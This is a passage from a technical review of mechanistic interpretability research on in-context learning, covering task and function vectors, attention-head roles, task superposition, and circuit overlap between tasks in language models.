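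On ordinary prompts, the heads mostly favoured recent examples. To test whether content also matters, the researchers wrote prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. In a capitalisation task, "A → A" is ambiguous because copying would give the same answer, while "b → B" rules copying out. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, even when the examples could not attend to one another. This preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts, so the keys must encode how informative an example is.

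When the researchers let the examples attend to one another again, attention concentrated further on the unambiguous ones. Attention between examples improved the function vector most consistently by changing the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Changes in the values had more varied effects.

### Heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it

Summing the outputs of many heads can hide disagreement among them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found such disagreement in three small Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four labelled pairs of digits, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B", and then a new pair to label, such as "6,3". If the hidden rule is that pairs adding up to more than 7 get an A, the right answer is A. A second family of rules depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain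 number.

Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the example labels. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the query the same, and measured how each head's direct contribution moved the answer. Wang calls heads "writers" if they supported the right label and "cancellers" if they opposed it. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families.

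Zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised accuracy on new prompts in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Zeroing the writers' outputs lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. For the smallest model and the first family of rules, the right label's advantage in log-probability fell by 0.25 without the writers, rose by 0.29 without the cancellers, and hardly changed without both. An experimenter who removed the whole group at once could have concluded that these heads did nothing for the task.

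An attention head's role also depends on the task. When Wang tested a group of heads that had acted as cancellers in a rule task, they supported the right answer on antonyms, so it would be a mistake to label a head a canceller in general.

The models tested could barely do the tasks. The smallest was right 54.6% of the time on the first family, with two labels to choose from, and removing the cancellers raised this to 61.4%. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, who kept only those with the highest average effect on the right answer. A head that usually suppresses the right answer would be unlikely to enter their sum, so Wang's result applies to the wider set of heads that respond to the task and doesn't show that a standard function vector contains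 many cancellers.

### The same relation in another format

If a function vector encodes "give the antonym", it should be roughly the same however the prompt presents the antonyms. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in GPT-J on 20 other templates, without examples, and still got 40.0% accuracy. But those templates differed only in the labels and separators around the pairs.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more drastically. They presented seven relations, including antonym, synonym and cause and effect, each in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. In two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions.

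The researchers then searched for heads that do represent the relation consistently. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair among 1,050 prompts and scored how well the similarity of the outputs predicted whether the two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different. The two top-ten lists shared at most one head in each of the four models.

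Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects on prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translation examples. After the query "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
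|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (parts of French words) | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector encoded the answer format as well as the relation. The concept vector had a similar effect whatever its source, and this generally held across relations and models. However, its gains were usually smaller, and it had little effect on prompts without examples.

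A head can therefore encode a relation such as "antonym" very consistently without being the part that makes the model produce antonyms. Even when the researchers patched activations between formats, the search for causal heads found the function-vector heads, not the concept-vector heads.

### When the task signal appears

Task vectors come from the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether vectors from other tokens work as well, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They marked each question in their prompts with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They took vectors from the two letters, the two colons and the line break, chose the best layer for each, and patched them into the same token of a prompt without examples.

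The activations at the colon just before the answer transferred the task well, but those at most other tokens did not. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the activations at tokens throughout the prompt. Information about the task is present almost everywhere, but only a few positions have activations that can make the model perform it. A classifier that recognises the task at a given token is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information there.

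For 12 of the 14 tasks, giving the model more examples raised accuracy with the vector as well as accuracy with the examples themselves. The two exceptions involved counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three. The models got much better at these tasks with more examples, but even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not compress into one vector. Alternatively, the vector may contain the information needed for counting, but injecting it may not restart the counting process.

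A vector could also guide answers of several words, but its influence faded when the answer consisted of independent subtasks. For more complicated tasks, the models relied on representations spread over several tokens.

### What a single vector cannot encode

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of why some tasks transfer poorly. They conjecture that an injected task vector works like a single example that is a weighted sum of the original examples. They derive this for a simplified transformer that uses linear attention (attention without the softmax function) and learns linear relations between inputs and outputs.

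With one example pair $(x_1, y_1)$, such a model predicts the answer to a query $x$ as

$$\hat y = W x, \qquad W \propto y_1 x_1^{\top}$$

The prediction is a multiple of $y_1$ for every query, so the matrix has rank one and cannot represent most tasks that run in both directions. Suppose $W$ has to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ again multiplies by $c$ again, which gives $x = c^2 x$. So $c$ is 1 or −1, and the only tasks left are copying and reversing the sign.

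The researchers tested this limit in LLaMA-7B with two-way tasks such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The table compares the model's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt to its accuracy with a task vector.

| Task | One way: examples / vector | Other way: examples / vector | Both ways: examples / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
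| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The letter task shows this most clearly. The model was perfectly accurate when given examples, but with the vector it found the right letter and got the case right only about half the time. The translation result is weaker evidence because the model struggled with two-way translation even with examples. The exceptions were copying and antonyms, where accuracy with the vector was 0.98 and 0.73. These are the tasks the theory allows if an antonym is roughly the negative of its opposite.

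I find the failure more convincing than the explanation. Real language models have softmax attention and MLP blocks, and nobody has shown that their later layers compute anything like a rank-one matrix. The scores might also have a simpler cause, which is that a task vector comes from a prompt ending in one query and so may encode only the direction that query requires.

The theory suggests injecting several vectors as a remedy. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B four examples of a two-way task. The model scored 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with a vector injected at the last arrow, and 72.5% with a different vector injected at every arrow. The gain is in the expected direction but small.

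### Memorised tasks and new ones

A model might recognise a task from its training, or it might work out an unfamiliar one from the examples. These are hard to tell apart in a large model because its training data covers such a wide range of tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on tasks they defined themselves.

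In the simplest experiment, each task is a loaded die, and the model has to predict the next roll from the previous ones. After training on three dice, the model's residual stream was close to

$$h \approx \mu + \sum_{k} \beta_k \theta_k + \nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all tasks, $\theta_k$ is the task vector of die $k$ and $\nu$ encodes the latest roll. The weights $\beta_k$ are never negative and add up to one. They closely followed the probability of each die given the rolls so far under Bayes' rule. In an invented example, two dice are equally likely at first, and one shows a six half the time and the other a sixth of the time. After one six, the first die is three times as likely as the second, so the weights should be 0.75 and 0.25. After two sixes, they should be 0.9 and 0.1.

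To check that the weights affect the output, the researchers set them to random values. The model's predictions moved towards those of the corresponding mixture of dice, and the divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 (zero would mean identical predictions). A large model might blend task vectors in the same way when one prompt mixes several tasks.

Yan and colleagues then trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the models treated an unfamiliar die as a mixture of the dice seen in training. When there were many, the models learned to estimate an unfamiliar die's probabilities directly from its rolls, and their activations on unfamiliar tasks lay in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the common tasks' vectors.

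The researchers suppressed each subspace in turn in the middle layers. They measured the damage as a percentage of the benefit the model gets from the context, so 100% means the whole benefit is gone.

| Experiment | Without task-vector subspace: common / new tasks | Without the other subspace: common / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
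| Linear regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In all three experiments, each intervention badly damaged performance on one kind of task and had little effect on the other. Suppressing random subspaces of the same size damaged performance on new tasks by only 2–3%, so the effect depends on which directions are suppressed.

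In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind a similar contrast in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. A network that has memorised its training chains pools information from the whole sequence into a vector that represents the current chain. Later layers use this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. A network that generalises finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts from what followed them, so it can handle a new chain without first identifying it.

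Yan and colleagues attribute the switch between memorising and generalising to the amount of data per task, since making the network wider only delayed it. Gibson and colleagues instead attribute it to which of the two circuits develops faster during training, and to an upper limit on how many chains the network can encode. They also found that the memorising design can generalise under some conditions, so a network does not necessarily need a separate circuit for new tasks.

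Some tasks may have no task vector even in a small model. When Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, the residual stream did not converge to a sum of a task vector and a token. It had to represent the full sequence of brackets so far, because the next bracket can depend on one much further back.

The researchers also looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as antonyms and translation. With more examples, the activations moved closer to the vector of the right task. When the researchers added an unnatural change to the input or the answer, the activations stayed nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the ordinary tasks in every model except Gemma-3-4B. They did not intervene on these models, so the causal evidence for separate subspaces comes only from the small transformers.

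## Can a model perform several tasks in a single forward pass?

Yan and colleagues found that a small transformer blends task vectors when the rolls so far could have come from more than one die. Xiong and colleagues put large language models in a similar position by giving them prompts with examples from several tasks.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong and colleagues used four sets of tasks:

- add two numbers and give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish;
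- take the name of a country and give its capital, give its continent or capitalise the name;
- take two numbers joined by "@" and copy the first, copy the second or add them;
- take a word and give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case.

Each prompt contained 20 examples of every task in its set, in random order, followed by one query. The researchers ran 100 prompts per set on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 72B.

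One addition prompt ended in "91 + 83 →". If the model never made a mistake and gave each task a probability equal to its share of the examples, the formula that weights each task's answer by the task's probability would give all four answers 0.25. Llama-3 70B gave "174" a probability of 0.52 and the three written-out answers 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Wrong answers share the remaining 0.02, so the uneven probabilities must mostly reflect a preference for digits rather than an inability to write the sum in words.

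The preferences varied between models. Qwen-1.5 favoured the English sum, while GPT-3.5 had no strong preference among the addition tasks but strongly preferred capitals in the country set. In the letter set, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter and a lot to wrong answers. The low probability could mean that the models gave the last-letter task little weight or that they performed it badly, and the formula cannot distinguish between the two.

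Measuring these numbers took more than one forward pass, because a written-out sum has several tokens. Xiong and colleagues fed the answer back to the model token by token and multiplied the probabilities. The first token must be at least as probable as the whole answer, so the model already splits its probability between the answers in the first pass. But it may not have computed the complete sum in that pass. For example, the French answer starts with "cent", which is correct for every total from 100 to 199.

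### A model trained on one task at a time

Ordinary training text may contain mixed lists, from which a large model could learn to mix tasks. To test whether a model needs such text to learn this, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters from scratch on eight tasks. Each task was to return the character at one fixed position in a string of eight different characters. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task.

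After training, the model received prompts that mixed examples returning the second character with examples returning the sixth. When the two kinds were equally common, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, and these probabilities changed with the proportions of examples. A second model, also trained on one task per prompt, learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9. It behaved similarly when the examples mixed adding 2 with adding 6.

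The retrieval experiment is better evidence about a single forward pass than the addition prompts, because each of its answers is one character. It also shows that a model can mix tasks without having seen mixed prompts.

### Uncertainty or parallel execution?

When a model divides its probability between two answers, it may be performing two tasks, or its output may only reflect uncertainty about which task the query calls for. The retrieval experiment helps distinguish between these explanations.

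Suppose a prompt has 12 examples for the second character and 8 for the sixth. If a model treated each prompt as having one task, with stray answers in 1% of the examples, every example would be at least 99 times more likely under its own task than under the other. The four extra examples would then favour the second character by $99^4$ to one, or about 96 million to one. The trained GPT-2's output instead roughly followed the proportions of examples in the prompt. It therefore looks like a prediction that each new line's task is chosen at random, with odds set by the earlier lines.

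That is still a form of uncertainty, and it explains the weights but not how the network obtains the answers. To give each character a probability of 0.5, the network must have retrieved both by its last layer. In this limited sense, it performs two tasks in one pass.

However, the model need not have two separate mechanisms. One attention head could attend equally to the second and sixth characters and copy both into the residual stream. This explanation fits the addition model less well, because averaging the two rules would mean adding 4, whereas the model favoured the results of adding 2 and adding 6.

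Mixed prompts also differ from ambiguous ones. In the capitalisation prompts of Wang and colleagues, one rule fits every example, so a model can identify it by attending to the unambiguous examples. Selecting examples this way cannot settle which task the query in a mixed prompt belongs to, because no single rule fits all of that prompt's examples.

### A transformer built to mix tasks

The transformer that Xiong and colleagues built by hand for their proof has seven layers and $K$ attention heads per layer, and it performs $K$ tasks in superposition. It carries out these steps:

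1. Apply every task to the input of every example and compare the result with the example's answer.
2. Record a 1 for a task when the two match and a 0 when they do not.
3. Average these records to get $p_i$, the share of the examples that fit task $i$.
4. Apply every task to the query and add up the results, giving more weight to tasks with a larger share.

The output is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w(p_i)\,g_i(x), \qquad w(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-2p}}$$

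where $g_i(x)$ is the result of task $i$ on the query $x$. The weight $w(p)$ equals $p$ when a task supplies half of the examples, but it is a poor approximation at the extremes. A task with no examples at all would get a weight of 0.27. The researchers note that a network could multiply by $p$ more accurately, and they leave this out partly because their measured probabilities also followed an S-shaped curve.

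This existence proof shows that the transformer architecture can run several tasks side by side. As Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no reason to think that training finds these weights. Their network also keeps each task in its own head and its own block of the residual stream, which is convenient for a proof but may be wasteful for a trained model.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a small attention model trained to solve two regression problems from the same examples. When the model had enough heads, each problem got its own pair. With only three heads, the model used all of them for both problems, and one head had a positive role in one problem and a negative role in the other. A shortage of heads can therefore lead tasks to share them, but this model is far simpler than a language model, so the result doesn't show whether Llama-3 uses separate or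 shared heads.

### Blending two task vectors

Xiong and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a pretrained model by extracting task vectors from Llama-3 8B, using prompts with one task and prompts with a mixture of tasks. They plotted the vectors in a plane chosen to separate the individual tasks. The vectors for mixtures of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those two tasks, and the vectors for equal mixtures of all three tasks lay near the middle. A plane shows only two of the thousands of dimensions in the residual stream, so the plot alone is weak evidence that the model blends the vectors.

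They therefore tested the idea by making blends themselves:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2$$

$V_1$ might be the vector for copying the first number, $V_2$ the vector for copying the second, and $\lambda$ a proportion between 0 and 1. They patched the blend into a prompt that contained a query but no examples. The model assigned probability to both tasks' answers, and the balance changed with $\lambda$. The later layers are nonlinear, so they could instead have turned the blend into something unrelated to either task.

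The blend only partly reproduced the effect. Compared with real mixed prompts, it gave more probability to irrelevant outputs, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. When the tasks were to write a number in German or Italian, irrelevant outputs received a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers were usually still the most likely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending is sufficient for task superposition but does not fully explain it. One likely reason is that the patched model has no examples to attend to, so its later layers cannot take any information from them. Even with an unblended task vector, the model is less accurate than with a prompt that contains examples.

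### Larger models

The researchers compared versions of Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks. Given a two-digit number, the model had to repeat it, negate it, add 1, subtract 1, double it or square it. Each prompt had 60 examples, divided among the tasks either equally or in one of two uneven ways. The researchers counted how many of the six right answers were among the model's six most likely outputs.

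Larger models generally had more of the right answers in their top six. Their probabilities were also closer to the shares of the examples, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero for a perfect match and about 0.18 for the four answers to "91 + 83".

The count is hard to interpret as a measure of how many tasks a model can do at once. An answer can be among the top six with a tiny probability, and a larger model is likely to be better at squaring a number even when that is the only task. Accuracy on each task alone would be the natural baseline for separating skill at individual tasks from the ability to do several at once.

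### Why the finished answer follows one task

Xiong and colleagues use the term "generation collapse" for what happens after the first token, when the model tends to continue with a single task. Bayes' rule explains why we should expect this. If $u_1$ is the first token of the answer, then

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}, u_1) \propto P(u_1 \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\,P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

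If the program that runs the model picks "cent" after "91 + 83 →", the probability of the French task rises to nearly 1, because it is the only one of the four addition tasks that makes this token likely. The next forward pass takes "cent" as part of its input, and the model continues in French. The first distribution also included the other answers, but the program discarded them when it picked a token.

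The collapse comes later if two answers begin with the same token. In a hypothetical example, a prompt could mix two ways of writing 174, "one hundred and seventy-four" and "one seven four". The token "one" fits both formats, so the model could remain divided between them until the second token. Keeping several answers going for longer requires generating more than one continuation. Xiong and colleagues point to a decoding method that does this by feeding the model blended token embeddings, so that one pass extends several drafts.

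### Subtasks that combine in one word

In a mixed prompt, the answers compete for probability, whereas the subtasks of a translation have to work together on every word.

A model can handle some requests with several parts without performing several tasks in a single forward pass. For example, it can give a country's capital and then its currency, forming the task representation for each part when it needs it. That may be why Li and colleagues' vectors lost influence over answers made up of independent subtasks.

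Lasnier and colleagues, who found largely separate heads for language and meaning, also tested whether these two groups of heads are enough to make a model translate. They averaged each head's output over translation prompts with examples, then added these averages to the residual stream at every token the model generated in response to new prompts. These new prompts contained a sentence between "Q:" and "A:", with no examples or mention of translation.

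In Gemma-3-12B, adding the outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group gave translations comparable to those from an instruction naming both languages. Adding the outputs of only one group worked much worse. Since the researchers added both sets of outputs in every forward pass, the model must have been able to use them together.

The language signal and the meaning signal can also come from different translation directions. For example, a meaning signal taken from English-to-Hindi prompts should work for translating into French if the language signal comes from English-to-French prompts. When the researchers combined signals from different directions, translation quality stayed about the same. The main exception was Wolof, a language the model handles badly.

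The heads' average outputs fit this result. The most important meaning head produced similar vectors across most translation directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. The most important language head produced similar vectors mainly when the target language was the same or a related one. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the tokens closest to the French language signal included "French", "Quebec" and "France", while those closest to the meaning signal came from many languages and scripts.

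When the researchers disabled heads, the damage to translation quality depended on the direction. When the model translated out of English, quality collapsed without the language heads and declined more gradually without the meaning heads. The pattern reversed when it translated into English, its default language. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage in both directions. Testing only one direction could therefore make either group of heads look less important than it is.

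This is stronger evidence for concurrent subtasks than the mixed prompts provide, because one output depends on both signals. But the experiments trace only how attention heads supply the signals, not how later layers combine "French" with the meaning of a sentence to produce a particular word.

### Calculating while copying

A model might also work on something its current output doesn't require. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits or working out $3^2 - 2$.

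They read the residual stream with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ affects the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

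At the token "ook" in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word during the fruit task was "orange" over a range of layers. During the calculation, the lens at the same token showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In both cases, the last layers switched to "edly", the token the model needed to continue copying. One forward pass at one position thus contained both the side task and the next piece of the sentence.

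The researchers ran many trials and counted each as a success if the target was the top word at any layer and position. Even by this lenient criterion, the success rate was close to zero without the instruction. With the instruction, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, which tended to rise with model size. An instruction to ignore the target made it appear less often, but still more often than with no instruction.

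The readouts do not prove that the model does the calculation at "ook", because attention could bring in results that the model had already computed while reading the instruction. Concepts also appeared almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned them as when it told the model to focus on them. This weakens the fruit result more than the arithmetic one, because the prompt never mentions the answer 7.

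Gurnee and colleagues propose that the words the lens finds belong to a small "workspace" for reasoning and report, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex reasoning. Copying and calculating may therefore depend on different parts of the activations, which would explain why the model can do both at once.

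### The cost of a second task

Two tasks that both need the workspace might interfere with each other. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) proposed a test of this in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the paper. They report that the model's arithmetic became moderately worse in a later analysis by Gurnee and colleagues when it also had to hold a concept in mind. The lens can find about 25 active words at a time, but many are aspects of the same idea. According to the later analysis, the workspace contains one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

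Dehaene and Naccache also describe a result that seems to conflict with task superposition. When the evidence in a prompt was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the workspace soon represented only one possibility. Xiong and colleagues found that outputs remained divided to the end. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of ambiguity. Applying the lens to a prompt with mixed tasks would directly test whether the results conflict.

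Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, measured how much a second task reduces performance, using only the models' behaviour. They interleaved the words of a sentence with sums, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked a yes-or-no question about the sentence. The models saw the sentence alone, with sums to ignore, or with sums to solve.

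Some sentences were implausible, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". A reader who relies on word order and common sense will take this to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences, and measured how much the gap grew when the model had to solve the sums. They excluded trials in which the model got the sums wrong, so it could not do well by ignoring the arithmetic.

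GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences in four of the six sentence constructions when it had to solve the sums. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed near 100%. Errors among these three models were most frequent with 30-digit numbers. For the other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, sums to ignore generally reduced accuracy about as much as sums to solve, which suggests that the jumbled text was the cause.

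A comparison with people showed a similar pattern, but only 14 of the 33 participants remained after exclusions, too few for the researchers to run statistical tests.

| Sentence | Alone | With sums to ignore | With sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

Emura and Sugawara attribute the models' errors to limited cognitive resources, since the input text was the same whether or not the model had to solve the sums. But a model that solves the sums writes the results before it answers the question, which puts more text between the sentence and the answer. The two tasks also extend over many forward passes, so the experiment cannot show whether they compete for the same heads or neurons within a single pass.

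## Do different tasks use the same attention heads and layers?

When a model performs two tasks on separate prompts, researchers can find a circuit for each task and compare the circuits. The circuits may overlap heavily because both tasks need the same operation, such as copying a word from the prompt, or because both circuits contain parts that the model needs for almost any text. Researchers learn little about either task from the second kind of overlap.

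### A copying circuit that serves two tasks

In the best-known case of reuse, Merullo and colleagues (2023) used path patching to trace two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The indirect-object task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the Colored Objects task, the model might read about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then have to give the pencil's colour. The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the text and copy it.

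GPT-2 Medium used nearly the same steps for both tasks. As in the circuit for Mary and John, some heads detect a repeated word, in this case the second "pencil", and mover heads in later layers copy one of the candidate words. The main difference is in the middle layers, where other heads influence which words the mover heads attend to. In the indirect-object task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer heads" collect the words "color" and "pencil" from the question and steer the mover heads towards the right answer.

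The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the analysis. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Four heads appeared only in the indirect-object circuit (three inhibition heads and one that makes the repeated name less likely), and the three content gatherers appeared only in the colour circuit. Two random sets of this size from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, which is a Jaccard index of 0.04. But Merullo and colleagues also point to a published circuit for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 small that shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

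The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the candidate colours instead of only the wrong ones, so their signal was too noisy to help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit act more like the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

The repair is better evidence for a shared algorithm than the 78% overlap is, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to predict how an intervention would affect another. However, they had chosen the two tasks because they expected them to need similar steps, and the overlap figure covers only attention heads, not MLP blocks.

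Later work found reuse in other groups of similar tasks. Li and Subramani cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that related tasks, such as continuing a list of numbers or a list of months, share a subcircuit. They also cite Mondorf and colleagues (2025), who found that similar operations for editing strings of symbols had overlapping circuits, and that circuits could be combined to represent more complex operations.

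Researchers can also test for reuse without comparing two circuits. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) filled prompts with varying numbers of the symbols B and C. They looked for heads in Pythia-410M that made the model's preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the counts. Then they gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Disabling eight heads chosen only on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. The eight heads therefore matter to both tasks, but the comparison with random heads doesn't show whether disabling them would also lower accuracy on an unrelated task.

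### Grammar, reasoning and arithmetic

If the overlap reflects a common algorithm, unrelated tasks should share fewer components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared the circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Five tasks tested formal competence, the ability to get the form of language right, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The other five tested functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world.

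The distinction between formal and functional tasks comes from neuroscience. According to one influential but disputed view, a network of regions in the human brain responds to grammar and word meaning but not to mathematics or reasoning. If language models had a similar network, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another but very little with the circuits for functional tasks.

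Hanna and colleagues confirmed only half of this. Formal circuits shared little with functional circuits, but they also shared little with one another. The results were different for cross-task faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit can reproduce by itself. By this measure, both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type.

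Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made a more controlled comparison between language and arithmetic. They also studied ten tasks in five models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. Several tasks used the same expressions for different purposes, so the researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the wording:

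- calculate "2 * 1 + 3";
- calculate the same expression written in words;
- write the expression in words without calculating it;
- name the part of an expression that has to be calculated first.

The circuits for calculating with digits and with words were relatively similar, but those for calculating an expression and for spelling out the same expression were not. The similarity between circuits therefore depended more on what the model had to do with an expression than on the symbols in it. The arithmetic circuits also overlapped little with those for three purely linguistic tasks and performed those tasks poorly.

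Kisako and colleagues added a task, finding the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence, to test whether models use the same circuit to parse sentences and arithmetic expressions. Parsing seemed the most likely place for the two to share a circuit because both have a nested structure. The circuit for the new task could not find the first step of a calculation, and the circuit for finding the first step could not analyse the sentence. Even the circuit for calculating an expression could not fully solve the first-step task. The researchers suspect that the models do not parse an expression step by step as a person would, and may instead handle several terms at once or rely on a collection of heuristics.

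They used one method to extract all the circuits and scored only the first token of each answer. Some models also did poorly on some tasks. For example, Qwen3-1.7B chose the right verb form only 43.2% of the time, so the circuit found for that task may not reflect an ability the model has.

### Why overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree

Overlap counts every edge equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the answer. In a hypothetical example, two tasks each have a circuit of 100 edges and share 10 edges, giving a Jaccard index of 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 edges carry most of the information to the final position, either circuit might still recover 70% of the other task's score. To explain their own results, Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few high-impact edges may route information for many tasks. Low overlap therefore does not prove that the tasks are independent.

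Conversely, two circuits of 100 edges each might share 90 of them, giving an index of 0.82, and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one edge that the other task requires.

Circuit size also matters. If a simple task needs only 1% of the edges, a rule that keeps 2.5% also includes edges the task barely uses, and some of these may help with other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions was reasonably good at calculating them, which the researchers attribute to surplus edges. When they kept only the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, spelling circuits did worse on other tasks, and the division between language and arithmetic remained clear.

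Scaling can exaggerate the transfer between tasks. Kisako and colleagues divide a circuit's faithfulness on another task by the faithfulness of that task's own circuit:

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{F(A,B)}{F(A,A)}$$

Here $F(A,B)$ is the faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A. If task A's circuit recovers 0.9 of the model's score on task A and task B's circuit recovers 0.18, the ratio is 0.2. But if task A's circuit recovers only 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.9. This would look like almost complete transfer, although neither circuit performs task A well.

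### Removing another task's circuit

Overlap and faithfulness don't measure whether removing the circuit for one task damages that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested specificity this way in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science test.

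They first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task by keeping the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The circuit for the task then consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. After removing it, they measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples and compared it with the losses from removing the other five circuits:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

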